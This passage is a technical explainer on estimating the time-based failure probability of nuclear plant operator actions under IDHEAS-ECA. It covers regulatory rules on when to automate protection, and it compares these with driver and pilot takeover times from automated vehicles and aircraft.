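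The figure of 5 in a billion shows the method's main weakness, which is that the formula extends a curve that fits ordinary crews far into a region with no data. Nobody has timed even a thousand crews on one diagnosis. Long before the probability gets that low, the crew is more likely to fail by misreading a gauge or skipping a procedure step than by running out of time. HCR/ORE does not cover those mistakes, so EPRI's approach estimates them with a separate method, the cause-based decision tree.

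HCR/ORE also treats the execution time as fixed, although some crews would take 20 minutes at the valve and others 35, so the analyst has to choose between the two columns. The experiments took place in simulators, so they provide no evidence about crews who have to walk through a plant during a fire.

### Comparing the time required with the time available

IDHEAS-ECA avoids the choice between columns by giving the whole of the time required a distribution. The time available can have one too. The NRC defines Pt as:

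Pt = P(Treqd > Tavail) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

F(t) is the probability that a crew has finished by time t, and f(t) is the probability density of the time available. For each possible deadline, the analyst takes the chance that the crew is still working and weights it by how likely that deadline is. If both times are lognormal and independent, the integral reduces to:

Pt = 1 − Φ[ln(median Tavail / median Treqd) / √(σa² + σr²)]

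Here σa and σr are the log standard deviations of the time available and the time required. If the time available is fixed, σa is zero and the formula has the same form as the HCR/ORE formula.

In the running example, ln(45/25) is 0.588. Three assumptions about the spread give three results:

| Time required (median 25 min) | Time available (median 45 min) | Calculation | Pt | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
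| σr = 0.3 | Fixed | 0.588 / 0.3 = 1.96 | 0.025 | 80% |
| σr = 0.5 | Fixed | 0.588 / 0.5 = 1.18 | 0.12 | 80% |
| σr = 0.3 | σa = 0.2 | 0.588 / 0.361 = 1.63 | 0.05 | 80% |

The crew runs out of time about once in 40 fires in the first case, once in 8 in the second and once in 20 in the third.

The same formula shows roughly what the factor of 2 means. If the time available is fixed at twice the median time required, Pt is about 0.01 if the log standard deviation is 0.3 and about 0.08 if it is 0.5. The 2004 panel did not derive its factor this way, but the calculation suggests that "a low probability of failure" was a fair description only if crews' times do not differ much.

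Pt also changes gradually, unlike the scoping result. When the job grows from 30 minutes to 31, scoping removes all credit, but Pt rises from 0.09 to 0.11 (with a log standard deviation of 0.3).

### From a single time to a distribution

Most plants have only a single number for each of these times. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles et al., 2024) reports that analysts typically reduce walk-throughs, training records and interviews to one number, which may be the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. The paper acknowledges that such point estimates have served the industry well, but warns that a single number can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions. The IDHEAS-ECA software accepts a single number for the time available but not for the time required.

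One solution is to estimate two percentiles. The NRC suggests asking what fraction of crews would finish by the shorter time and by the longer one. If 25 minutes is the median and 40 minutes is the 95th percentile, the log standard deviation is ln(40/25) / 1.645, or 0.29, and Pt is 0.02 when the time available is fixed at 45 minutes.

But "the slowest crew takes 40 minutes" does not specify a percentile. The answer depends heavily on which one the analyst picks:

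| If 40 minutes is the | Log standard deviation | Pt |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 99th percentile | 0.20 | 0.002 |

The highest result is about 30 times the lowest, although all three are consistent with the same two observations. If the slowest crew was one of ten, treating its time as the 99th percentile would be hard to defend.

The other solution is to use a spread estimated from existing data. PNNL analyzed completion times from the Operator Reliability Experiments and proposed a log standard deviation of 0.28 for any action. The analyst uses a typical time directly as the median, but treats a cautious time as the 95th percentile and divides it by 1.585 to get the median. In the running example, a median of 25 minutes gives a Pt of 0.018.

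The NRC cautions that this may be too optimistic for work outside the control room, because PNNL derived the spread from actions inside it. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) raises a further doubt. It summarizes PNNL's analysis and a later one by NRC staff, which added times from the Halden simulator studies. Crews' times vary a great deal for control room actions that take less than about 20 minutes, and vary less for longer ones.

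Chang expresses the spread as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. Here is what different error factors would mean for the running example:

| Error factor | Log standard deviation | Basis | Pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.585 | 0.28 | PNNL's general value | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.42 | Chang's tentative bound for long actions | 0.08 |
| 6 | 1.09 | Widest spread in the experiments | 0.29 |

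The valve action takes 25 minutes, so the last row is probably too pessimistic for the action as a whole, though it might suit the 5-minute diagnosis. The first row is hard to accept without plant data, because most of the 25 minutes is spent working outside the control room, and Chang reports that there are few timing data for such work. An analyst could reasonably start with an error factor of 2 and check whether using the other factors changes the plant's total risk much.

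### Which curve to use

PNNL compared four distributions with the experimental data and found that the lognormal fitted best. On that basis, the NRC recommends the lognormal for the time required. Chang reports that it also generally fits the larger set of data better than the alternatives. These results are reasonable evidence that the lognormal describes most crews, but weaker evidence that it describes the slow tail, which matters most when the margin is large.

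The times for some actions do not fit any smooth curve. If the staff fall into two distinct groups, such as those who have used a portable generator and those who have not, the NRC lets the analyst enter five percentiles instead.

There is much less evidence about the time available. The NRC suggests starting with a lognormal distribution and then trying others. It demonstrates this on an invented action. The time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24 minutes, and the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35 minutes.

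| Distribution of the time available | Pt |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

The Weibull result is nearly nine times the lognormal one and about 190 times the result for a fixed time, even though the median is the same in every row. The difference comes mainly from the short deadlines. The lognormal curve puts the 5th percentile at about 26 minutes and the Weibull curve at about 23, close to the time a slow crew needs. The NRC fitted the curves to the median and the 95th percentile, so the shape of each curve determined its short end. Since crews fail when the deadline comes early, it would be safer to estimate the 5th percentile directly and fit the curve to that.

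The NRC warns that using a fixed time available underestimates Pt. Two years later, Chang recommends fixed values as an interim solution because there is little information about how the time available varies. The error depends on which fixed value the analyst uses. In the running example, fixing the time at its median of 45 minutes lowers Pt from 0.05 to 0.025, while fixing it at the 5th percentile, about 32 minutes, raises Pt to 0.19. A plant that already uses a pessimistic deadline may therefore be overestimating Pt.

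### What the experts contributed

PNNL also asked experts about good practices, limitations and cautions in estimating the two times. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop with four HRA specialists from the NRC and two PRA specialists from industry. Two more industry experts answered by email.

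Unlike the 2004 panel, the workshop did not elicit numbers, so it provides no independent support for 0.28 or any other spread. Coles and colleagues focus on how to run such an exercise. PNNL's technical recommendations on time are in a companion report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) – Time and Time Uncertainty* (NRC RIL 2024-03).

### When a slow crew also has less time

The integral for Pt treats the time available and the time required as independent, but one crew's habits can affect both. For example, if the cue is a step in a procedure, a slow crew can reach that step late, which shortens the time available, and then also take longer over the action. The NRC cites simulator studies in which some crews worked quickly through the early steps and left themselves more time for later ones, while others used up time they would need.

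If the two times are lognormal with a correlation of ρ between their logarithms, the combined spread becomes √(σa² + σr² − 2ρσaσr). With the values from the running example (σr = 0.3 and σa = 0.2), the results are:

| Correlation | Meaning | Pt |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Slower crews tend to have less time | 0.09 |
| 0 | The times are independent | 0.05 |
| +0.5 | Slower crews tend to have more time | 0.013 |

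A positive correlation is also possible. A small leak drains a tank slowly, which gives the crew more time, but its symptoms may also take longer to recognize. For most fires a negative correlation seems more likely, because the same people work through both the delay and the action. In that case, assuming independence would make the plant look safer than it is.

The crew's actions can also change the deadline. In Chang's example, operators adjust the feedwater flow, which affects when the water level in a steam generator reaches its limit. He suggests that dynamic methods, which simulate the plant and the crew together, may handle this better than a fixed distribution. A more modest improvement for a conventional PRA would be to time the same crews through the whole scenario and record each crew's delay alongside its time for the action.

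### Adding the chance of a mistake

A crew with enough time can still do the wrong thing. IDHEAS-ECA calls the probability of this Pc and combines it with Pt:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

To estimate Pc, the analyst considers how a crew could fail to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action or coordinate with other teams. Each kind of failure has a base probability that depends on how familiar the scenario is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is. The analyst then multiplies the base by a factor that accounts for other conditions, such as noise or poor training. In a hypothetical case, the base is 0.005 and two other conditions each have a weight of 1.5. Each condition adds 0.5 to the factor, so the result is 0.005 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.01.

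If that is the only way the valve crew could fail, Pc is 0.01. The HEP is then 0.035, 0.13 or 0.06 for the three values of Pt calculated earlier. Running out of time accounts for most of the risk in every case. Better procedures would help mainly by making the crew faster, since removing every mistake would lower the first HEP only from 0.035 to 0.025.

The formula works only if each cause of failure is counted in only one term. The NRC defines Pc on the assumption that there is enough time, and Pt on the assumption of a normal pace "without complications." Time pressure belongs in Pc, as a condition that makes mistakes more likely. A shorter deadline can therefore raise both terms without double-counting, because a hurried crew may finish late or may make a mistake. The analyst would count the same effect twice if they marked time pressure in Pc and also added minutes to the time required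 for the mistakes it causes.

The timing data make it hard to avoid counting some errors twice. Chang points out that IDHEAS defines the time required as the time a crew takes without cognitive errors, but that the simulator records include crews that made them, such as a crew that starts in the wrong procedure and later returns to the right one. An analyst who fits a curve to these records therefore counts some of the errors in both Pt and Pc.

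An invented variant of the running example shows how large the effect could be. One crew in 20 starts in the wrong procedure and loses 30 minutes, so the median time for these crews is 55 minutes instead of 25. The log standard deviation is 0.3 for both groups, and 45 minutes are available.

| Treatment of the error | Pt | Pc | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in Pt, nothing in Pc | 0.061 | 0 | 0.061 |
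| Error-free runs in Pt, all errors in Pc | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| All runs in Pt, all errors in Pc again | 0.061 | 0.05 | 0.108 |

The first row is correct for this example because about a quarter of the crews that make the error still finish in time. The second row is slightly too high because it treats every error as a failure. The third row is too high by about three-quarters.

Leaving runs with errors out of Pt can cause the opposite problem. IDHEAS-ECA lets the analyst reduce Pc if the crew could notice a mistake and correct it. The NRC allows this credit only if the cue comes early enough to leave time for the correction. If the analyst applies the credit without checking the time, a crew that corrects its mistake but opens the valve too late is counted in neither Pc nor Pt, because the credit removes its mistake from Pc and Pt includes only crews that never made one.

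Fatigue and an unfamiliar scenario overlap too. The NRC lists both among the reasons why the time required varies, and both also affect Pc. Counting them in both places can be correct, since a tired operator may walk more slowly and also turn the wrong valve, but the analyst should record which effect each number represents.

### Sixty seconds to leave

Pt can also apply to actions much shorter than opening a valve. At a plant that processes nuclear fuel, a worker who sees or senses a release of uranium hexafluoride, a toxic compound, has to leave at once for a safe place. *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applies IDHEAS-ECA to this response in a confined space, a large space and an outdoor area. The analysis fixes the time available at 60 seconds in each setting and models the time required with a normal distribution based on analysts'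 estimates.

NRC guidance for fuel facilities uses a coarse index for such responses. When the demand is rare and unplanned, the index is −1 or −2, or roughly a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01. Franklin and colleagues argue that the index is not enough to distinguish between workplaces and that the result may not be conservative.

With so little time, a few seconds can change the result. Suppose a worker needs 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds (both figures are invented):

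| Change | Pt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| The worker notices the release 5 seconds later | 0.07 |
| The worker notices the release 10 seconds later | 0.16 |
| The time available also has a standard deviation of 10 seconds | 0.08 |

A 10-second delay would make almost no difference to the valve crew, but here it raises Pt about sevenfold. Replacing the normal curve with a lognormal curve that has the same median and 95th percentile changes Pt far less, from 0.023 to 0.026, because the deadline is not far out in the tail.

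The fixed 60 seconds therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the worker's speed. Both analyses use the same available time, although a release would probably spread differently in a confined space than in the open air. Franklin and colleagues did test other values for the large space, which is sensible given how much influence this assumption has.

### Revisions and criticism since 2024

According to Chang, an NRC working group that applied IDHEAS-ECA to the agency's own plant models found that analysts needed better guidance on how to specify the uncertainty in the times and how to choose the cognitive failures and conditions that determine Pc. In October 2024 the NRC was still developing instructions for Pt, along with a desktop guide intended to make different analysts' results more consistent. The NRC (2025) announced in a January memo that the group's report, RIL 2024-17, would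 soon appear with recommendations for improving the method.

The basis for Pc also has gaps. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, reviewed other HRA methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. None of the methods separates three base conditions from the rest as IDHEAS-ECA does. Most also multiply the effects of different conditions, whereas IDHEAS-ECA adds the weights before multiplying. The studies that tested this seemed to favor adding, but Baweja and colleagues concluded that both features of IDHEAS-ECA needed more data.

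Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, criticize the method for focusing its uncertainty guidance on Pt and leaving the uncertainty in Pc largely unquantified. They built a simplified version of the Pc calculation and fitted it to 21 rows of synthetic data designed to resemble the NRC's human error database. In three test cases, the 95th percentile of the resulting HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They suggest the ratio could reach 5 to 10 where fewer than three data entries support a condition.

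Those ratios are only a rough guide. Two of the three test cases included conditions with fewer than three entries, but their ratios were no higher than 3.6. The model also limits every weight to between 1 and 5, so even a condition with no data cannot add much uncertainty. Radziszewski and Sakurahara describe the results as preliminary and are repeating the analysis with the full method and the real database.

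The criticism of Pc is fair, but Pt is still imprecise despite more guidance. In the running example, raising the log standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies Pt by almost five, and there are few data from outside the control room to show which value is more accurate.

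## Human backup for failed automatic protection in nuclear plants

In the running example, the slowest crew needs 46 minutes to open the valve with a 6-minute detour, but has only 45. A designer who wants to claim credit for that action, or make it unnecessary, has five main options.

| Remedy | Effect on the timeline | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automate the action | Nobody has to finish it in time | New equipment, which may also act when it should not |
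| Lengthen the window | Later deadline | Larger tanks or a different cooling system |
| Give an earlier cue | Shorter delay | More sensors, and often more false alarms |
| Act in advance | Work starts before anything has failed | Loss of equipment that might have kept working |
| Simplify the task | Shorter time required | New controls or tools, which the event may also damage |

If the target is a percentage margin, shortening the task is the most efficient of these options. A typical crew would reach a 100% margin with either 5 more minutes available or a task 2.5 minutes shorter.

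### What the remedies cost

A larger water supply can postpone the deadline for operator action. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, gives the example of a plant with so much cooling water that nobody has to start a system early in the accident. But extra water does not always give the crew more time. Suppose an action stops being useful when a tank runs dry, and the tank loses 5 cubic meters a minute. Another 50 cubic meters would postpone the deadline by 10 minutes. But if the alarm is still set to the same water level, it also sounds 10 minutes later, so the crew gains no time unless the designer raises the alarm level as well.

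Passive cooling, which relies on effects such as gravity instead of pumps, can lengthen the window much further. It is easier to include in a new design than to add to an existing plant.

A second detector may be enough to give operators an earlier cue, as in the cable chase at Wolf Creek. Setting an alarm to trigger closer to normal conditions is cheaper, but it will cause more false alarms, and a crew that has seen many of them may take longer to believe a real one.

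Acting in advance has a less obvious drawback. If operators cut power to a valve as soon as they confirm a fire, damaged wiring can no longer move the valve, but operators cannot move it from the control room either. Suppose only one fire in 20 would damage that wiring. In the other 19, the crew has disabled a working valve, and someone must walk to it if the plant later needs it in a different position.

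Storing a ladder beside the valve or adding a switch in the control room could simplify the task. The ladder is cheap. The switch would eliminate the walk to the valve, but it depends on cables that a fire could burn.

Automation removes the time limit on people but adds the risk of unwanted operation, such as a needless reactor trip. A safety pump that starts by itself can also do harm, as the spray pump at Wolf Creek could. Automating some actions could also make the crew less reliable at those that remain. The NRC warns that people in highly automated plants mainly monitor, and that having too little to do can make them miss tasks or perform them late.

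### An early attempt to price automation

The NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* describes an attempt to weigh these drawbacks. In 1978 the agency identified a need for a time criterion to determine which actions plants had to automate. Its 1982 evaluation assumed that automatic controls failed about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators failed once in 100 demands in the stressful period soon after an accident began and once in 1,000 later.

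The NRC estimated that automating some operator actions would cost $72 million across 143 plants and avoid 7,800 person-rem (the total radiation dose across everyone exposed). That is about $9,200 per person-rem, and the NRC gave the issue medium priority.

The estimated benefit looks too low. The published figures match a calculation in which the NRC multiplied the risk from operator error by the share of emergency actions that operators perform, which it put at 10% early on and 50% later. That risk already includes only what operators do, so multiplying by their share appears to discount it twice. Without this step, the benefit would be about 38,000 person-rem, at roughly $1,900 per person-rem. The NRC thought a more specific analysis could change its result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction, so neither the published estimate nor this one is strong evidence for or against automating.

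The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements. It concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based emergency procedures and completed risk studies had addressed the concern.

### The time intervals in ANSI/ANS-58.8

Meanwhile, US industry had written its own criterion, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984). It set the minimum times that designers had to allow before crediting an operator's action. If a plant needed a faster response, designers had to provide automatic protection or change the design.

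The next edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), kept this purpose. Under it, the designer calculated one interval for diagnosis and another for the operator's action. Work outside the control room had separate requirements.

These intervals resemble cognition time and execution time, but they are deliberately cautious allowances, not estimates of how fast a crew works. A conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, describes the 1984 criteria as simple timing rules for preliminary design, with conservative margins and delays built in. Suppose, for example, that the rules allow 10 minutes for diagnosis and 5 for the action, but the action must be completed within 12 minutes. The designer would have to automate it even if every simulator crew finished in 8 minutes, unless the designer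 could use the plant's own performance data. The 1994 edition listed such data among its exceptions.

The NRC reviewed the 1994 edition while preparing NUREG-1852, and it was probably the industry standard whose data the NRC found too broad for manual actions in fires. The NRC accepts how the standard breaks an action into parts, but cautions that the standard's time intervals may be inaccurate for digital control rooms because they were validated on analog controls.

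The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. The title no longer includes "Design", and the scope now includes identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements for time-limited manual actions. The standard therefore covers keeping an action achievable at an operating plant as well as deciding whether to automate it.

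### Thirty-minute rules

Many European regulators use a single figure instead of calculating an interval for each action. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and to work without operator help for about that long. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes for existing reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that a conservative design analysis might not credit operator actions in the control room for the first 30 minutes, or elsewhere in the plant for the first 60.

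WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the initiating event, while ONR counts them from when the operators become aware of it. Suppose a pipe breaks at minute 0, an alarm alerts the operators at minute 5 and someone must act at minute 32. The design meets WENRA's rule with 2 minutes to spare but falls 3 minutes short of ONR's.

The valve action in the running example would get no credit under the IAEA's figure for work in the plant. A typical crew opens the valve at minute 40, but the analysis could not credit an action started before minute 60, when core damage begins. The action could still get credit in a PRA. ONR applies its 30-minute expectation to design-basis analysis, which covers the accidents a plant must be built to withstand, and expects best estimates of operators' times in probabilistic studies.

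A fixed rule is useful early in design, before anyone has written the procedures or trained a crew. It also prevents designers from using an optimistic time estimate to avoid automation. However, it does not account for how hard the action is, so pressing one button in response to a clear alarm has the same limit as a difficult diagnosis. Both European rules allow exceptions. WENRA accepts earlier actions if the plant justifies them, documents the procedures and regularly practices them in a full-scope simulator. ONR lets operators of simpler facilities argue that the 30-minute rule should not apply.

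The NRC does not set a time after which operator actions are exempt from evaluation. It reviews an action more closely if the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes.

### Replacing automation with people

Some US plants replaced automatic functions with operator actions. The NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (Information Notice 97-78, 1997) warned plants about a recent increase in such changes. Other changes had shortened the time operators had to respond, often without enough thought about how people would perform.

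One of its cases was the switch to recirculated water at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, which must happen before the refueling water storage tank runs out. The NRC had approved a semiautomatic design in which some valves moved automatically and operators took more than 10 further actions.

In March 1996 the plant's owner changed the emergency procedures so much that the NRC considered the result essentially a new design. Operators had less time, and in some cases the flow of water to the core would stop during the switch. For a small pipe break, the owner assumed that 11.3 minutes were available, or about a minute per manual step if the new sequence had as many as the old one.

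The NRC found too little evidence that crews could make the switch in the worst case, when the valve between the tank and one set of pumps failed to close automatically and human backup mattered most. The procedures contained extra steps for that failure, but the simulator could not reproduce it, so the owner had timed crews only when the valve worked and those steps were unnecessary. The analysis also left out delays from operators' mistakes.

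At the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, the emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake, so operators would have to shut off less important cooling loads. To give them time, the owner began assuming that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action.

Information Notice 97-78 did not ban replacing automatic actions with operator actions, but many such changes required the NRC's approval first. It repeated an earlier NRC position that operators cannot substitute for automatic protection of a reactor's safety limits, and that they should replace other automatic actions only temporarily. It also quoted a condition from ANSI/ANS-58.8 that operators may perform a safety-related action only if one mistake in one manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

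### When a software fault disables automatic protection

A plant with digital protection needs human backup even when it has automated everything it should. Reactors have several redundant protection channels so that the plant stays protected if one fails. If all the channels run the same software, one hidden defect could disable them together (a common-cause failure). The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Branch Technical Position 7-19, 2024) warns that most digital systems are too complex to test fully.

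For each such failure, the plant's owner must show that the plant can reasonably prevent it or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little risk. One way to limit the effects is to provide a second means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. This can be an existing system, a new automatic system or an operator, as long as the response comes in time.

The main control room must also have independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core, unless the owner can justify an equally safe alternative. The plant cannot take credit for an operator action just because a manual control exists. The control's signal must connect to the safety equipment downstream of anything the fault could disable, because a command sent through the failed software would not work.

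The independent displays matter because operators may need to notice that something has not happened. After a pipe break, for example, they have to notice if the emergency pumps have not started as expected. If the faulty software also controls the displays, it might show the pumps running. Where a fault disables alarms instead of protection, the NRC allows the owner to assume that the operators fail, or to calculate a new human error probability (HEP) and justify it with the remaining indications.

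Operators backing up a failed digital protection system may have more time to act than an ordinary design analysis would allow. The NRC treats software failures that disable digital protection as beyond the design basis, so the plant's owner can use realistic assumptions about temperatures, flows and working equipment to calculate the time available. The extra minutes can make an action feasible, but they depend on the plant being in a typical state when the fault occurs.

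### Checking that the operators are fast enough

For the human part of the review, the NRC relies on Chapter 18 of its Standard Review Plan, NUREG-0800. Attachment A to that chapter describes a process with four phases:

1. The owner analyzes the time available from the plant's response and the time required from a documented sequence of steps.
2. A separate team checks the estimates, for example with walk-throughs or a partial simulator.
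3. Operating crews perform the action in real time on a simulator that matches the plant.
4. The owner monitors whether crews can still perform the action as the plant, its procedures and its training change.

The analysis may include only the alarms, displays and equipment that would still work, and it starts with the minimum crew. If the action needs more people, the owner has to add the time needed to call them in. The second phase needs at least two methods of checking if the situation is complex or there is less than 30 minutes of spare time.

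The NRC does not require a percentage margin for these actions. One acceptable margin is the longest time needed to recover from any single credible operator error. This has a clearer basis than doubling the time required, but it depends on which errors the owner considers credible. If the owner included errors that took as long to correct as the slowest in the Halden experiment, it could not credit any action with less than 35 minutes to spare.

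In the third phase, the crews' average time must not exceed the estimate from the first phase. Each crew's time plus the margin must also be less than the time available. In an invented case, 20 minutes are available, the estimate is 8 minutes and the margin is 6:

| Crew times (min) | Average | Slowest crew plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7.75 min | 16 min | Pass |
| 5, 5, 6, 15 | 7.75 min | 21 min | Fail |

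The second group fails because of one crew, even though its average passes. This standard is stricter than Wolf Creek's feasibility test, which required only one successful demonstration. At an existing plant, every crew takes part, and the simulated events for digital protection should include a range of software and display failures. Doing so would have revealed the gap at Salem.

Even so, crews in a validation test probably expect something to go wrong. In the plant, the software might have worked for years before it failed, so a crew could take longer to doubt it. The fourth phase may not detect this delay, since the NRC does not expect plants to repeat the full simulator test.

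### Using a second automatic system

If the crews are too slow, the owner has to change the design or the operating strategy. If no manual strategy works, the NRC advises the owner to consider automation. For digital protection, this means a separate system that does not share the fault.

Many reactors already have a backup that shuts them down if the normal trip fails, and the NRC lets owners credit it if it covers the same events and is not vulnerable to the same defect. A new backup does not have to meet every standard for safety-related equipment, but it must be good enough to work under accident conditions.

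A second system can also send commands that conflict with the first system's, so the designer has to decide which takes priority. It can operate when it isn't needed, too. These drawbacks are easiest to justify where protection must act within seconds or a few minutes. If an hour is available and the operator has a clear, independent display, the operator may be the simpler backup.

### What has changed since 2023

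In May 2023 the Commission broadened its 1993 policy to let owners use risk calculations to decide how much protection a plant needs against a software failure. They could conclude that it needs no second automatic system. The NRC released a revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19 for comment that October and issued it as Revision 9 in May 2024.

Under the revision, a common-cause failure is not risk significant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity by less than one in 10 million per year. The simplest calculation assumes that the software always fails when needed, which can require operators to be very reliable. If an event that needs the protection occurs once in 1,000 years, and only an operator can then prevent core damage, the HEP must be below 0.001 to meet the core damage limit.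 If the time required has a log standard deviation of 0.3, the time available must be more than 2.5 times the median, even if crews failed only by running out of time.

The owner can instead assume that the software fails less often. At a failure probability of 0.01, the HEP could be as high as 0.1. But the owner would have to justify that failure probability, and the NRC acknowledges that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. Under the risk-based route, justifying the assumption about the software could therefore be harder than assessing the crew's performance, which is already difficult.

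The method for checking the crew has changed less. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* still lists the December 2016 revision of Chapter 18 as the latest. The NRC's guidance on displays and controls is newer, with the fourth revision of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) published in January 2026.

Advanced reactors may get a different review. Under interim guidance for the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, reviewers write a human-factors plan for each application instead of using Chapter 18, because the NRC wrote its existing criteria for large light-water reactors and expects the new designs to pose less risk.

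## Taking over from automated cars and aircraft

A driver or pilot who takes over from automation may have only seconds to act, whereas a nuclear crew that backs up a failed protection system usually has minutes and has practiced on a simulator. How closely a driver is watching the road depends on the level of automation, which the engineering standards body SAE International defines on a numbered scale. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the road. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals the driver to take over.

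The nuclear timeline roughly fits both cars and aircraft:

| Nuclear term | Car with level 3 automation | Boeing 737 MAX with a false sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The request to take over | Unexpected nose-down movement and heavier controls |
| End of the system time window | Collision, or the limit of what the system can handle | The crew can no longer recover from the dive |
| Cognition | Look up, understand the traffic, choose a response | Recognize which of several alarms matters |
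| Execution | Steer or brake until the car is under control | Level the aircraft and switch off the motor that is moving the tail |

Researchers and regulators in these fields do not use the nuclear terms, so the table is an interpretation. The table fits cars better than aircraft because a pilot's early responses can postpone the deadline.

Driving researchers call the time between the takeover request and the system limit the "time budget." This corresponds to the time available, counted from the cue as in NUREG-1852. Their "takeover time" runs from the request to the driver's first response, so it is only part of the time required, which also includes the time the driver needs to avoid the obstacle.

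### The rule for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval requirements for systems that steer and control speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

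The car must issue a "transition demand" when it needs the driver. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit without the driver's help. For an unplanned event, such as a load that has fallen on the road, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The sequence is then:

1. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver.
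2. Within 4 seconds, it escalates the demand.
3. After at least 10 seconds without a response, it starts a "minimum risk maneuver," which brings the car to a stop with the hazard lights on. Braking should normally not exceed 4 meters per second squared (m/s²).

After a severe failure of the car or the system, the maneuver may start immediately.

The 10 seconds are not a deadline for the driver, who can still take over while the car is slowing down. They determine how far ahead the system has to plan. If the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs the following distances:

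| Speed | Distance in the first 10 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m in 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | About 520 m in 19 s |

At a constant 130 km/h, a car that detects an obstacle 200 meters ahead would reach it in 5.5 seconds, well before the 10 seconds are over. The regulation requires the car itself to perform an emergency maneuver once it can avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more. In this example, that would happen after about 2 seconds.

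The regulation also has a check similar to the nuclear staffing check. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed availability in the last 30 seconds. These signs can show that a driver is awake and in position, but not that the driver could understand the traffic ahead.

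### How long drivers take

The best-known summary of takeover times, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

Comparisons within the same study showed what made drivers faster or slower:

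| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (few studies) | −1.41 s |

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report measures variation between averages, not between individual drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to widen the spread between drivers.

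Drivers seem to speed up when they have less time, though they may then react worse. This complicates any comparison of time required with time available. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. By contrast, the nuclear crews in the small study described earlier took about as long in urgent scenarios as in less urgent ones.

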